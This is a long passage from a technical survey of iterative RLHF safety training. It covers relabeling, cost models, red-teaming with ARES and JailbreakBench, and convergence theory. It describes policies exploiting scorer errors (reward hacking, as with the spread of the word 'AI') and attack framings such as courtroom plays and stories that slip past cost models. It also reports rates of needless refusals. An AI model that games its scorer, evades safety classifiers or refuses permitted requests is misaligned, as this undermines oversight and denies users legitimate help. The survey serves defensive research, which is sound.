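Retraining on the policy's own responses can even make a scorer's errors worse, according to Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. They trained a simulated policy to find the peak of true quality in a ten-dimensional space, using a small neural network as the reward model. The network learned from only the 50 most recent samples and received 5 new ones per iteration, so each sample dropped out after ten iterations. The policy first moved toward the peak, then drifted away as it exploited the network's errors. The drift was most likely when the network was too small to represent true quality, and standard retraining worked much better with a larger network.

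A likely explanation is that a small scorer can fit the newest samples only by becoming less accurate elsewhere. If the developer has also discarded the older samples, further training can undo the earlier corrections. This supports pooling data across rounds, although Wolf and colleagues still saw improvement when they kept only the latest round's data. Their rounds were far longer, and each added 1,000 new comparisons.

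Gauthier and colleagues propose that the policy should take account of how its responses will change the next scorer. They start from a mathematical result about a policy that plans ahead in this way. Such a policy would be less attracted to overrated responses, because labels on those responses will soon lower the scores. The simplest practical version adds a multiple of

R_new(x, y) − R_old(x, y)

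to the reward, where R_old and R_new are the reward models before and after the latest update. If retraining has just lowered a response's score from 5 to 3, the policy gets an additional penalty proportional to 2. The idea is that a falling score indicates that the old one was too high, and that the new one may still be.

They tested a related correction for pairwise comparisons on a policy with 1 billion parameters. A language model judge rated the corrected policy's answers better on 242 of 817 questions and the standard policy's better on 201, with 374 ties. A version with access to the true preferences won by a wider margin, 440 to 256. Both policies in each comparison used retrained reward models, so the results show that standard retraining can be improved, but not that it was worse than no retraining.

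Correct labels can also leave a problem in place if they measure something else. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately trained a policy whose better responses tended to contain the word "AI". A language model then ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. It didn't favor the word, but it correctly ranked the better responses higher. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the higher-ranked response contained "AI", while in 0.12% only the lower-ranked one did. The reward model learned to favor the word, and reinforcement learning raised the share of responses containing it from 19% to nearly 100%.

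Hahm and colleagues then ran five rounds of relabeling, pooling the data and restarting from the initial policy each time. The word "AI" spread as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first, but more slowly in the fourth. The fifth round largely suppressed it. By then most of the new pairs had "AI" in both responses, so training on them did not further raise the reward for using the word. Response quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round, because the policy's good responses were so closely linked to its use of the word.

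The rankings were right from the start, so this loop diluted a misleading pattern instead of correcting wrong labels. A cost model might not have this problem if the unwanted content is itself harmful. Under Safe RLHF's safety labels, for example, a response with a sexist claim should be labeled harmful even if it is the better of two. The labels would not help with content outside the harm categories, such as subtle brand promotion. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between bias and quality, and it is an open question whether ordinary training produces such links.

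### Relabeling for harm

Safe RLHF is the clearest example of the full loop with a cost model. In each of three rounds, Dai and colleagues generated three to six responses per prompt with the current model, had crowdworkers label them, and trained new reward and cost models before training the policy again. On separate evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the initial model's responses harmful and 2.45% of the final model's.

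That is a large improvement, but relabeling was only one possible cause. The policy also received more training each round, the researchers changed the mix of prompts, and they added red-team prompts from the second round on. They did not run a version of the experiment that kept the first cost model fixed while making the other changes.

The cost models' accuracy doesn't show whether relabeling worked either. They ranked pairs correctly 74% to 76% of the time in all three rounds, with no clear trend. But each round's data came from a different policy and a different mix of prompts, so the models may have improved on harder cases without their accuracy rising. Overall accuracy also doesn't measure how often a cost model passed harmful responses from the policy trained against it, which is the error that relabeling should repair.

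More recent work on harm often relabels the policy's responses without retraining the scorer. In each cycle, *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025) uses a language model judge to grade the current model's responses to a set of medical prompts, trains the model on those grades with two different methods, and chooses the better result for the next cycle. This keeps the training data close to the model's current behavior. But the same judge also evaluates the resulting models, so if it misses a type of harm, it can do so in every cycle and again in the evaluation.

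Retraining the scorer automatically requires another reliable source of labels. *Cooper* (2025) updates the reward model during policy training and reports less reward hacking, but it relies on rules that identify correct answers with high precision. No comparably precise rule exists for most kinds of harm.

Relabeling with another safety classifier would repeat many of the original judge's mistakes. Lee and colleagues tested two open classifiers on the 30 harmful responses that the commercial judge Jev had confidently passed before training. Llama Guard 3 also confidently missed 15 of them, and WildGuard missed 16. If Llama Guard 3's errors had been independent of Jev's, it would have missed only about 3. A new version of Jev had 29 confident misses on the same test.

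Human labels avoid some of these shared errors, but random samples may contain few confident misses. Late in Lee and colleagues' main run, 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts were suspected confident misses, and in their audit, people confirmed about 13% of suspected misses. If both rates applied to the same responses, a person would have to read about 1,400 of them to find one confirmed miss. Relabeling random samples is therefore most efficient at finding an error after the policy has made it common, when the damage to the policy is already greatest. To find errors sooner, a developer has to choose which responses people read instead of sampling them at random.

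## Whether relabeling policy samples closes the gaps that attacks open

Relabeling alone leaves most of these gaps open, because people label only responses to prompts in the pool, and attackers choose prompts that the pool rarely or never contains. Adding the attack prompts to the pool fixes much of the problem, but people still can't label harmful responses that the policy currently refuses to write.

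The available experiments fit this picture but don't test it directly. Training on general safety data gives a policy partial protection against attacks, and training on the attacks themselves adds more. None of the studies below compares relabeled policy samples with attack data while keeping everything else the same.

### The coverage problem

Let e(x, y) be 1 if the cost model puts a response on the wrong side of zero and 0 if it doesn't, so the average of e is the error rate. Pool prompts come from a distribution p(x), attack prompts come from another distribution q(x), and the same policy answers both. Then

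E_attack[e] = E_pool[e · q(x)/p(x)] ≤ M · E_pool[e]

where M is the largest value of q(x)/p(x). The policy's probabilities cancel because π(y|x) appears in both distributions. If the policy has changed since the labeling, they don't cancel, and the ratio can be larger still.

This guarantee is useful when the attacks resemble the pool. If no prompt is more than twice as common among the attacks as in the pool, M is 2, and a 3% error rate on the pool means an error rate of at most 6% on the attacks.

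Now suppose attackers present every harmful request as dialogue for a courtroom play, and one in 100,000 pool prompts uses this framing. M is then 100,000, and the bound on the attack error rate is 3,000, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. To guarantee an error rate below 10% on these attacks, the developer would need an error rate below one in a million on the pool.

No tighter bound holds without further assumptions. A cost model that is wrong on every courtroom prompt and right on everything else has an error rate of 0.001% on the pool and 100% on the attacks, and the developer couldn't detect this problem from overall accuracy.

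Some bounds replace the largest ratio with an average. Pandit and colleagues use one for a method that samples several responses and picks one by its scores. It includes the square root of ε(x), the mean squared error of the scores on prompt x, multiplied by the square root of

Σ_y π*(y|x)² / π_ref(y|x)

This sum is large when the best policy, π*, favors responses that the starting policy rarely produces. Averaging over prompts in the same way would lower the courtroom example's bound from 3,000 to √(0.03 × 100,000), or about 55, which is still useless. Pandit and colleagues' bound also takes the error on each prompt as given, so it can't show that the error on an attack prompt is small.

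More labeling helps slowly. Suppose people label 20,000 randomly sampled responses per round, each to a different prompt. After three rounds, the chance that they have never seen the courtroom framing is

(1 − 1/100,000)^60,000 ≈ 55%

The attacker uses the framing every time, but it would take about 300,000 labels, or 15 rounds, to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. With four labeled responses per prompt, 60,000 labels cover only 15,000 prompts, and the chance of missing the framing rises to 86%.

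Training makes exploited responses more common, but it doesn't make any prompts more common. If the prompt pool stays fixed, an attack's framing is as rare in the tenth round as in the first.

All of this describes the worst case. A cost model might score an attack response correctly without having been trained on the attack's framing, especially if the harmful text looks the same whichever prompt produced it. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) offers some support. It tested safety classifiers on prompts from automated attacks and on the responses to them. The classifiers' confidence generally matched their accuracy better on the responses than on the prompts, perhaps because attacks change prompts more than responses.

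But some attacks change the responses too. A policy that accepts a role may answer with a story, and Eiras and colleagues found that some judges miss far more harm in stories. We therefore need experiments, not the bound, to determine how well a cost model generalizes to an attack.

### What changes when attack prompts join the pool

Suppose a red-teamer reports the courtroom framing and the developer adds 1,000 prompts that use it to a pool of 100,000. The framing's share of the pool rises to about 1%, and M falls to about 100. The bound is still useless at a 3% error rate, but the developer no longer needs it, because a round of 20,000 labels now includes about 200 responses to courtroom prompts, enough to measure the cost model's error on them directly.

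The policy's responses determine what the cost model can learn from those 200 labels. If 30% of the responses are harmful, people label about 60 harmful responses and 140 safe ones. Any harmful responses that the old cost model passed were joint failures, and the new cost model can learn to catch them. In this case, relabeling works as well as it does on ordinary prompts.

If the policy refuses 999 times out of 1,000, there is an 82% chance that all 200 responses are refusals. In that case, every label is correct, but the cost model gets no example of harm in this framing. If it would score a harmful courtroom scene as safe, it has a Type A error, a scoring mistake on text that the policy doesn't write, and relabeling leaves that error in place. The new labels could even make the error worse, because a cost model that also reads the prompt could learn from uniformly safe courtroom responses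 to treat the framing itself as a sign of safety.

Sampling settings can make this more likely. Dai and colleagues sampled responses at several temperatures, up to 1.2, and higher temperatures give more variety. But at each step they kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 96% at a given temperature, every response sampled at that temperature will start with that token, and labelers won't see harmful responses that start differently.

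The hidden error matters when the policy changes. Under Safe RLHF, for example, reliable refusals can reduce λ, and the policy may then start to answer courtroom prompts. If the cost model scores the harmful answers as safe, training reinforces them, and the Type A error becomes a joint failure. The next round of relabeling can catch it, but only after the policy has trained on the wrong scores.

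To find the error sooner, the developer needs harmful responses from a model other than the policy. In ARES, Liang and colleagues get them from the attacking model, which has lost its tendency to refuse, so they can find Type A errors immediately. But the policy's own harmful responses may look different, so a scorer trained on the attacking model's text may still miss some of them.

### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

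In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues combined relabeled policy samples with only a limited subset of red-team prompts.

| Round | New red-team prompts | Limit on average cost | Cost model's safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0 | 95.62% |
| 2 | Yes | −3 | 84.54% |
| 3 | Yes | −3 | 85.88% |

Safety accuracy here means the share of responses that the cost model puts on the correct side of zero.

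Harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on an evaluation set that included 10% of the prompts from each round of red-teaming, public prompts, and new prompts written for the 14 harm categories. Dai and colleagues don't report a separate harm rate for the attacks, which could be high even though the overall rate is low. If attacks made up 5% of the evaluation set and half of them succeeded, the resulting harmful responses would be 2.5% of all responses, roughly the whole reported rate.

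The paper includes five attacks that had worked on an earlier policy, and the final policy refuses all of them. For instance, it no longer discusses murder weapons or writes a program that judges officials by race. These examples show that training can stop known attacks. They are weaker evidence that it can stop new ones, because the final policy may have been trained on the same prompts.

Each round's test data came from a different policy and a different mix of prompts, so the cost model's lower accuracy after the first round doesn't show that attack prompts made it worse.

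Those differences could produce the whole drop without any change in the cost model. Suppose the model is right on 96% of clear cases and 70% of borderline ones, such as partial refusals. Its accuracy is 95.5% if 2% of the test data is borderline, and 84.6% if 44% is. A policy that has learned to avoid obvious harm could plausibly increase the borderline share that much.

A fair comparison would test all three cost models on the same responses. Dai and colleagues came close when they trained a single cost model on balanced data from all three rounds. It scored 85.83% on balanced test data, but they don't report how the individual rounds' models scored on that data.

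Dai and colleagues credit red-teaming with making the later policies more harmless, but the training settings also changed between rounds. Besides the stricter limit, the multiplier moved in larger steps, and the weight on imitating example data fell from 8 to 2 and then to 1. The KL penalty in each round measured distance from the previous round's policy, so the final policy could move much further from the original than a single round would allow.

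The two data sources overlap because a labeled response to a red-team prompt is also a fresh sample from the current policy, so one label provides the benefits of both. The first-round pool also drew on Ganguli and colleagues' work, so it probably contained attacks on other models. To separate the effects of the two sources, a developer would need one run that relabels responses to the old prompts only, and another that adds attack prompts but keeps the old cost model.

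### Repairing the scorer with targeted attacks

Liang and colleagues ran a more controlled test with ARES. They trained a policy for helpfulness, then gave it safety training in two ways, each time retraining the reward model before optimizing the policy against it. One version used 10,800 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. The other used 4,000 examples that ARES had found by attacking this policy and reward model.

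The table gives the share of responses that a judge model rated completely safe. The last row gives the share of harmless prompts that the policy refused.

| Test | Before safety training | 10,800 general pairs | 4,000 targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARES attacks | 28% | 67% | 96% |
| HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| StrongREJECT prompts | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | 74% | 82% | 96% |
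| Needless refusals (XSTest) | 7% | 9% | 10% |

General data removed about half of the failures on both the ARES attacks and HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. None of that data came from attacks on this policy, so the repair partially transferred. Targeted data removed 94% of the failures on the ARES attacks and 80% on HarmBench. The HarmBench result matters more, because ARES was designed to repair the failures its own attacks expose. Knowledge and math scores stayed close to the original model's.

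The judge's strict standard, which counts only a complete refusal as safe, may explain part of the difference. The targeted policy even did much better on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts than the policy trained on PKU-SafeRLHF data. The repair may have generalized well, or the targeted policy may refuse more firmly.

The refusal rate on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts with alarming words, is evidence against blanket refusal. But ARES disguises its attacks as ordinary professional work, and XSTest doesn't measure whether the policy now refuses real professional requests that resemble those attacks.

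The policy was less safe when the reward model wasn't repaired. A policy trained on 3,000 successful ARES attacks with the original reward model was safe on 86% of HarmBench prompts, compared with 95% when Liang and colleagues repaired the reward model first. The 86% policy was trained on fewer examples, but that doesn't explain the gap, because the full method reached 91% with only 2,000.

Three other automated red-teaming methods, also paired with the original reward model, reached 81% to 83% on HarmBench and caused more needless refusals (13% to 19%). All four policy-only versions scored below the 88% reached with general data and a retrained reward model. Adding attack prompts to the pool is not enough if the reward model still scores the responses wrongly.

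Attack data isn't always better than general data. ARES normally favors the kinds of attack that have worked before. When Liang and colleagues made it choose kinds of attack at random, the repaired policy was safe on 88% of HarmBench prompts, the same as with general data, and on 91% of StrongREJECT prompts, slightly worse than with general data. Much of the advantage of attack data seems to come from concentrating on the system's weaknesses.

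The training mix also included general helpfulness data and FalseReject, a dataset meant to reduce needless refusals. Removing FalseReject raised needless refusals from 10% to 19% and safety on StrongREJECT prompts from 97% to 99%. Removing the helpfulness data raised needless refusals to 14% and lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 56% to 51%. Attack data pushes the scorer and the policy toward caution, so a developer who uses it to fix false negatives also needs harmless examples to limit false positives. Relabeling the policy's responses to attack prompts wouldn't supply enough of these.

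Liang and colleagues also tested the reward model by itself and found that the repair had changed it as well as the policy. The reward model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench rose from 93.2% to 97.6%. The largest gain, from 78.7% to 94.8%, was on a set of prompts that a model should decline to answer. Accuracy on harmless prompts fell from 95.2% to 93.4%, a small increase in false positives. By contrast, Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on general quality had left their reward model's safety score almost unchanged.

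The judge model that selected the failures for training also measured the final safety rates. Researchers had checked its verdicts only on responses from the search for failures, and a repaired policy might produce subtler harm that the judge assesses less accurately. The design offers some protection because the policy was trained on the repaired reward model's scores and never on the judge's.

ARES's search keeps an attack prompt only if ShieldGemma, a safety classifier, flags it as harmful, so prompts whose harm ShieldGemma misses never enter the repair data.

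When Liang and colleagues repeated the red-teaming on the repaired system, the share of attempts that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. That is a large drop, but it was measured only on the same family of attacks. Liang and colleagues warn that ARES, which uses only single messages, may miss harm in long conversations, and that they didn't design it to defend against optimized strings of characters.

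At a 4.3% failure rate, a persistent attacker could still find a failure in about 23 attempts on average, compared with fewer than two before the repair. Liang and colleagues describe the remaining failures as mostly ambiguous cases and expect that removing them would cause many more needless refusals, but they did not test this with a second repair.

The comparison doesn't test relabeling without attacks, which is the most relevant alternative here. The 10,800 general pairs were a static dataset, not fresh samples from the policy under repair. The targeted examples differ from them both in using attack prompts and in reflecting this system's current mistakes. Some also contain the policy's own harmful responses, which is a form of relabeling. A third version, with 4,000 of the policy's own responses to ordinary prompts, labeled by the same judge, would show how much relabeling can do on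 its own.

### Protection without attack data

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that a fixed cost model can protect against unfamiliar harmful prompts. They trained a cost model once, on the public BeaverTails dataset, and never relabeled any policy samples. They then tested 3-billion-parameter policies on HarmBench, which they had not used for training or model selection. GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of responses and picked the less harmful one.

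The Safe RLHF policy won 68.1% of comparisons with the model it started from, tied 20.4% and lost 11.5%. A large improvement on unfamiliar harmful prompts therefore didn't require relabeling or attacks on the policy.

Chittepu and colleagues also replaced the limit on average cost with a constraint on the whole distribution of costs. Sort a policy's responses by cost and let Q(q) be the cost at fraction q of the way up, so Q(0.5) is the median. The new constraint is

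∫ w(q)·max(Q_start(q) − Q_policy(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

where the integral runs from 0 to 1, Q_start describes the starting model, and κ is the required improvement. The weight w(q) sets which part of the distribution matters most. With w(q) = 3q², for example, a reduction at the very top counts four times as much as one at the median.

That version won 30.4% of comparisons with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, lost 20.7%, and tied the rest. Another version that emphasized high costs won 28.0% and lost 19.9%. The version with equal weights had no clear advantage, winning 38.0% and losing 39.8%. Not every version that emphasized high costs did better, and some results varied by more than ten percentage points across three training runs.

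These gains came from using the same cost model differently. A constraint on high costs can't directly penalize a harmful response that the cost model mistakenly gives a low cost, so the cost model probably already scored much of the harm that the new constraint removed as harmful. Better use of the scores can reduce policy errors under attack without correcting the cost model's false negatives.

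The test is also milder than a real attack, because HarmBench is a fixed set of prompts that nobody adjusted to find this policy's weaknesses. A benchmark's prompts may be only moderately unlike the training prompts, whereas an attacker can search for prompts that make the ratio in the coverage bound as large as possible. The judge also only compared responses with each other, so a winning response may still have been unsafe.

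### Attack examples in the cost model's training data

Pandit and colleagues also used a fixed cost model, but they trained theirs on 2,500 labeled examples that included successful attacks. Their method, CS-RLHF, also replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit.

In one test with 120 new attack prompts, the CS-RLHF cost model classified 98 of the Safe RLHF policy's responses as unsafe, compared with 14 of the CS-RLHF policy's. But the CS-RLHF policy had been trained to lower that model's scores. Tests on JailbreakBench, a public set of attack prompts, are better evidence because people judged the responses. They rated 86 of 200 responses unsafe under Safe RLHF and 17 of 200 under CS-RLHF.

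Pandit and colleagues then trained policies with each combination of cost model and objective and tested them on the same 200 prompts. They also ran WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, on the responses.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe (people) | Safe and helpful (people) | Safe (WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
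| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

By the human count, the new cost model alone added 14 percentage points and the new objective alone added 10.5. Together they added 34.5, which is 10 more than the sum of their separate gains. A better cost model seems to help more when the objective enforces its scores firmly. However, in a separate test, a larger fixed penalty brought every response below the cost limit but made many of them much less helpful.

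In Pandit and colleagues' earlier test, the Safe RLHF cost model flagged all 534 harmful responses in ordinary test data, yet a policy trained with that model still gave unsafe responses to 43% of the JailbreakBench prompts. Either the cost model fails to flag harmful responses to attacks, or it flags them and training failed to remove them. Scoring the 86 unsafe responses with the cost model would show which, but Pandit and colleagues don't report those scores.

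The improvement from the new cost model also can't be credited to attack examples alone, because the model started from a chat model that already had safety training and learned from safety labels without pairwise comparisons. The attack examples may also have made this benchmark easier for it, since Pandit and colleagues modeled 200 of their prompts on JailbreakBench's design.

They also trained a version of their cost model on ordinary Safe RLHF data. On the ordinary test data, it missed 8 of the 534 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 22 of the 466 safe ones, so the design works well even without their attack examples. They tested that version only as a classifier. Training a policy against it and running JailbreakBench again would show how much of the protection depends on having attacks in the data.

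## What it would mean for the process to converge

Developers who keep relabeling and red-teaming hope that the process will eventually settle down, which can mean three different things:

- Retraining reaches a stable point. People label the current policy's responses, the developer retrains the cost model on those labels and optimizes the policy against it again, and neither model changes.
- The attacker and the policy reach an equilibrium. A fixed scorer judges the policy's responses, and neither side can improve its result by changing only its own behavior.
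- An attacker comes up empty. It uses its whole budget of attempts and finds no harmful response.

The process can reach a stable point even if a red-teamer can still break the policy with prompts from outside the pool. In all three cases, the policy may still give harmful responses if the people or models that judge harm are wrong.

### When retraining changes nothing

Performative prediction is the study of models that influence the data they later learn from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

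A cost model influences its data through the policy. Let φ stand for the cost model's parameters and D(φ) for the labeled responses of a policy optimized against it. (Wolf and colleagues apply the framework to reward models in the same way.) Retraining on the latest responses means choosing

φ_new = the φ with the lowest average loss on data from D(φ_old)

At a stable point, this step returns the same φ. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

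ε < γ/L

Here ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters change by a distance d, the data distribution may move by at most εd, measured by how far probability has to travel on average to turn the old distribution into the new one. L limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply on both sides of its minimum, so a small change in the data can't move the minimum far. (The original paper writes β for L, but that β has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

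Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εL/γ. Over ten rounds, a ratio of 0.5 shrinks the distance about a thousandfold, while a ratio of 0.9 may leave more than a third of it. At 1 or above, convergence is no longer guaranteed, and Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases in which retraining never converges. They found similar failures when the loss isn't smooth or has no minimum curvature.

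Sharp policy optimization makes ε large, so the condition is harder to meet. The tilting formula from earlier is a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves a tight limit on how much those probabilities can change when the scores change. With a KL penalty of strength β, they change by at most 1/(2β) times the change in the scores. The factor 1/(2β) is 0.5 at β = 1, 5 at β = 0.1, and 5,000 at the β of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used.

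In the three-response example, suppose retraining raises the disguised answer's predicted cost from −0.5 to −0.3. At β = 1, its share of responses falls from 2.6% to 2.1%. At β = 0.1, the same small correction cuts it from 71% to 25%, so the next round's data look very different.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that policy optimization generally violates the condition, because small changes in a reward model can greatly change the best policy. A stronger KL penalty would help. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) uses the same idea for games with very many players, where a high enough temperature (the counterpart of β) makes repeated responses converge. But a strong KL penalty limits how much training can improve the policy. The developer could instead raise γ by penalizing large parameters, but the cost model would then fit the labels less closely.

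Even if retraining converges, the stable cost model may make mistakes on text that the policy doesn't write. In the nurse example, nearly all the new labels would be on refusals, where the cost model is already right, so retraining can keep producing the same cost model.

Perdomo and colleagues also distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest loss on the data it causes. Even an optimal cost model may be undesirable, because labels become very easy to predict if the model makes the policy refuse everything. Gauthier and colleagues describe another bad outcome, a suboptimal equilibrium that repeated retraining can reach when the reward model is linear.

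### Learning from every round

If old data is kept, convergence no longer requires a weak response, although what converges is different. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example that we can restate in terms of harm. Suppose a crude cost model predicts the same chance of harm, θ, for every answer on a topic. If θ is at least ½, the policy answers cautiously and people label every answer harmless. If θ is below ½, the policy answers less cautiously and people label every answer harmful.

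If θ starts at 1 and each retraining uses only the latest labels, θ alternates between 1 and 0 forever. If each retraining instead uses the average of all labels so far, θ goes 1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, and so on toward ½. The cost model then converges, but the policy keeps switching between cautious and harmful answers, so about half of its answers remain harmful. To reduce that share, the cost model would have to use the content of each answer to distinguish harmful answers from cautious ones.

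Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, generalize the example. They consider the whole sequence of models from T rounds of retraining on all past data, and imagine deploying one of them at random. On the data that this mixture produces, no single model has an average loss that is lower by more than

(G²/2γ)·(ln T + 1)/T

where G is the largest possible gradient. The result holds however strongly or abruptly the data respond, so it allows for sharp policy optimization and even for an attacker who reacts to each new model. It is weak after a few rounds, though. If G²/2γ is 1, the bound is 0.60 after four rounds and 0.056 after 100. The randomness matters too, because a single stable model may not exist, as in the example, or may be too hard to compute.

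An older argument for pooling data comes from robotics and games. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studies programs that learn by copying an expert. A driving program that learns only from the expert's own driving gets no examples of recovering from a mistake, so one error can lead to many more. If it errs 0.1% of the time in situations the expert encounters, it could average up to 10 mistakes over 100 steps, instead of the 0.1 that its error rate suggests.

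Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the program drive, asks the expert what it should have done in each situation, adds the answers to all earlier data and trains the next version on everything. Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds, at least one version has

loss on its own situations ≤ loss of the best single version on all the pooled data + a small remainder

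For tasks of T steps with unlimited samples per round, the remainder is of order 1/T after roughly T rounds. With a small fixed number of samples per round, the proof requires on the order of T² rounds.

In a relabeling loop, the cost model takes the place of the program, the annotators take the place of the expert, and the policy's responses are the situations. The argument then assumes that the annotators label the responses correctly. It also assumes that the loss is bounded and has a minimum curvature, which a neural network's loss generally lacks as a function of its parameters. Finally, it assumes that one cost model can fit the data from every round; otherwise, the first term on the right stays large. Gauthier and colleagues' small reward model did not meet this last assumption because it couldn't represent true quality.

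*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that retraining can converge without a loss that is convex in the parameters, but this result needs a different assumption about how the data respond.

### An equilibrium between attacker and policy

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a game in which an attacker writes prompts and a policy answers them. The paper uses this game to motivate Self-RedTeam, which trains one language model in both roles. A fixed reward model gives each unsafe response −1 and each safe response a score between 0 and 1. A refusal gets 0. The policy tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it.

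Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, the policy's response to every possible prompt scores at least 0. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium policy gives an unsafe response to some prompt.
2. The attacker could send only that prompt and hold the average score to −1. Its equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, so the average score at equilibrium is −1.
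3. The policy could refuse everything and score 0 against any attacker.
4. The policy would therefore gain by switching, so this was not an equilibrium.

The theorem guarantees a score from the reward model. If the reward model gives 0.5 to a response that refuses but then supplies the harmful instructions, an equilibrium policy can respond that way every time.

A false positive causes a different problem, because step 3 needs every refusal to count as safe. If the scorer flags some refusals, as the Safe RLHF cost model does, a policy that refuses everything could still earn −1 on some prompts, and the proof fails.

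An equilibrium policy can also be useless. Suppose that on one harmful prompt, no response scores above 0. If the attacker always sends that prompt and the policy refuses everything, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues include harmless prompts in training and penalize the policy for refusing them. They treat such requirements as limits on the allowed strategies and say that the theorem still applies. But these limits rule out a policy that refuses everything, so step 3 needs another fallback. A policy that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely would work, if the model can learn to tell them apart.

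Liu and colleagues also note that the theorem describes an equilibrium without promising that training will reach one.

### Why alternating responses can cycle

Suppose an attacker can hide a harmful request in a story or in a request for code. The policy can guard against stories, against code, or against both. A successful attack gives the attacker a payoff of 1. Guarding against both makes the policy less helpful, which lowers its payoff by 0.1 and raises the attacker's by 0.1.

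| Attack | Policy guards against stories | Against code | Against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Code | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Suppose each side responds only to the other's latest move. The attacker uses stories, so the policy guards against stories. The attacker then switches to code, the policy switches to guarding against code, and the attacker goes back to stories. The policy never guards against both, because guarding against only the latest attack always scores 0.1 better.

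One of game theory's two standard remedies is fictitious play, in which each side responds to the average of the other's past moves. Once stories and code each make up more than 10% of past attacks, the policy's best response is to guard against both. In any zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, these averages converge to an equilibrium, though individual moves may keep changing.

The other remedy, double oracle, keeps a list of strategies for each side. It finds an equilibrium using only the listed strategies, adds each side's best response to that equilibrium from the full game, and repeats until neither side has anything to add. Suppose the attacker's list begins with story attacks and the policy's list begins with guarding against stories. The attacker adds code attacks, and the policy adds guarding against code. With only those strategies, both sides mix evenly and half of the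 attacks succeed. The policy then adds guarding against both, which lowers its cost from 0.5 to 0.1. The attacker has no better reply, so the procedure stops. It always stops in a finite game, because each repetition adds at least one strategy until none are left to add.

Softer responses can also prevent cycling. Nair gives a condition for this in games where both sides choose by softmax, which makes better moves more likely but not certain. If the policy in this example can guard against only one kind of attack at a time, the responses converge when the temperature is above 0.5. At 0.25, they settle into a cycle in which the attacker swings between using stories 98% and 2% of the time. But at a temperature of 1, well above the threshold, a policy that faces only story attacks guards against them just 73% of the time.

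### Two exploits and a forgetful scorer

The cost model can also cycle. Suppose a newly trained cost model fails to flag harmful stories and harmful code. In each round, the policy restarts from its original version and exploits one of these errors, people label its responses correctly, and the developer trains a new cost model from scratch. The new model can learn to catch both kinds of harm, but it catches only the kinds that appear in its training data.

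| Round | Latest labels only: policy exploits | New cost model catches | All labels: policy exploits | New cost model catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stories | Stories | Stories | Stories |
| 2 | Code | Code | Code | Stories and code |
| 3 | Stories | Stories | Nothing | Stories and code |
| 4 | Code | Code | Nothing | Stories and code |

If the cost model is trained on only the latest labels, it forgets one exploit whenever it learns the other, and the process never ends. Training it on all the labels ends the process after two rounds. With k exploits, this takes at most k rounds, as long as each round reveals at least one new exploit.

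Forgetting is rarely this complete. Wolf and colleagues' reward models improved even when trained only on the latest round, probably because successive policies produced many similar responses.

### When the attacks never run out

The guarantee of at most k rounds depends on k being finite. If attackers can keep inventing disguises, a cost model that catches every past exploit still misses the next one. If prompt length is capped, the number of possible prompts is finite, so double oracle would eventually stop. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens, so the fact that it would eventually stop has no practical value.

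Policy optimization has a more manageable list of exploits because it restarts from a known policy and is subject to a KL penalty. In the three-response example, a disguised answer scores one point more than a refusal. At β = 0.1, it becomes more common than the refusal only if its starting probability is above about 1 in 37,000. A prompt can have at most about 37,000 responses that likely, although many rarer ones could still add up to a substantial probability. A red-teamer who writes the prompts has no such limit.

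Generalization could help, since training on one labeled story may enable the cost model to recognize thousands of others. If each round removes half of the remaining successful attacks, ten rounds remove 99.9% of them, but that rate is not guaranteed. An endless variety of attacks can also violate DAgger's assumption that one cost model of fixed size fits all the data.

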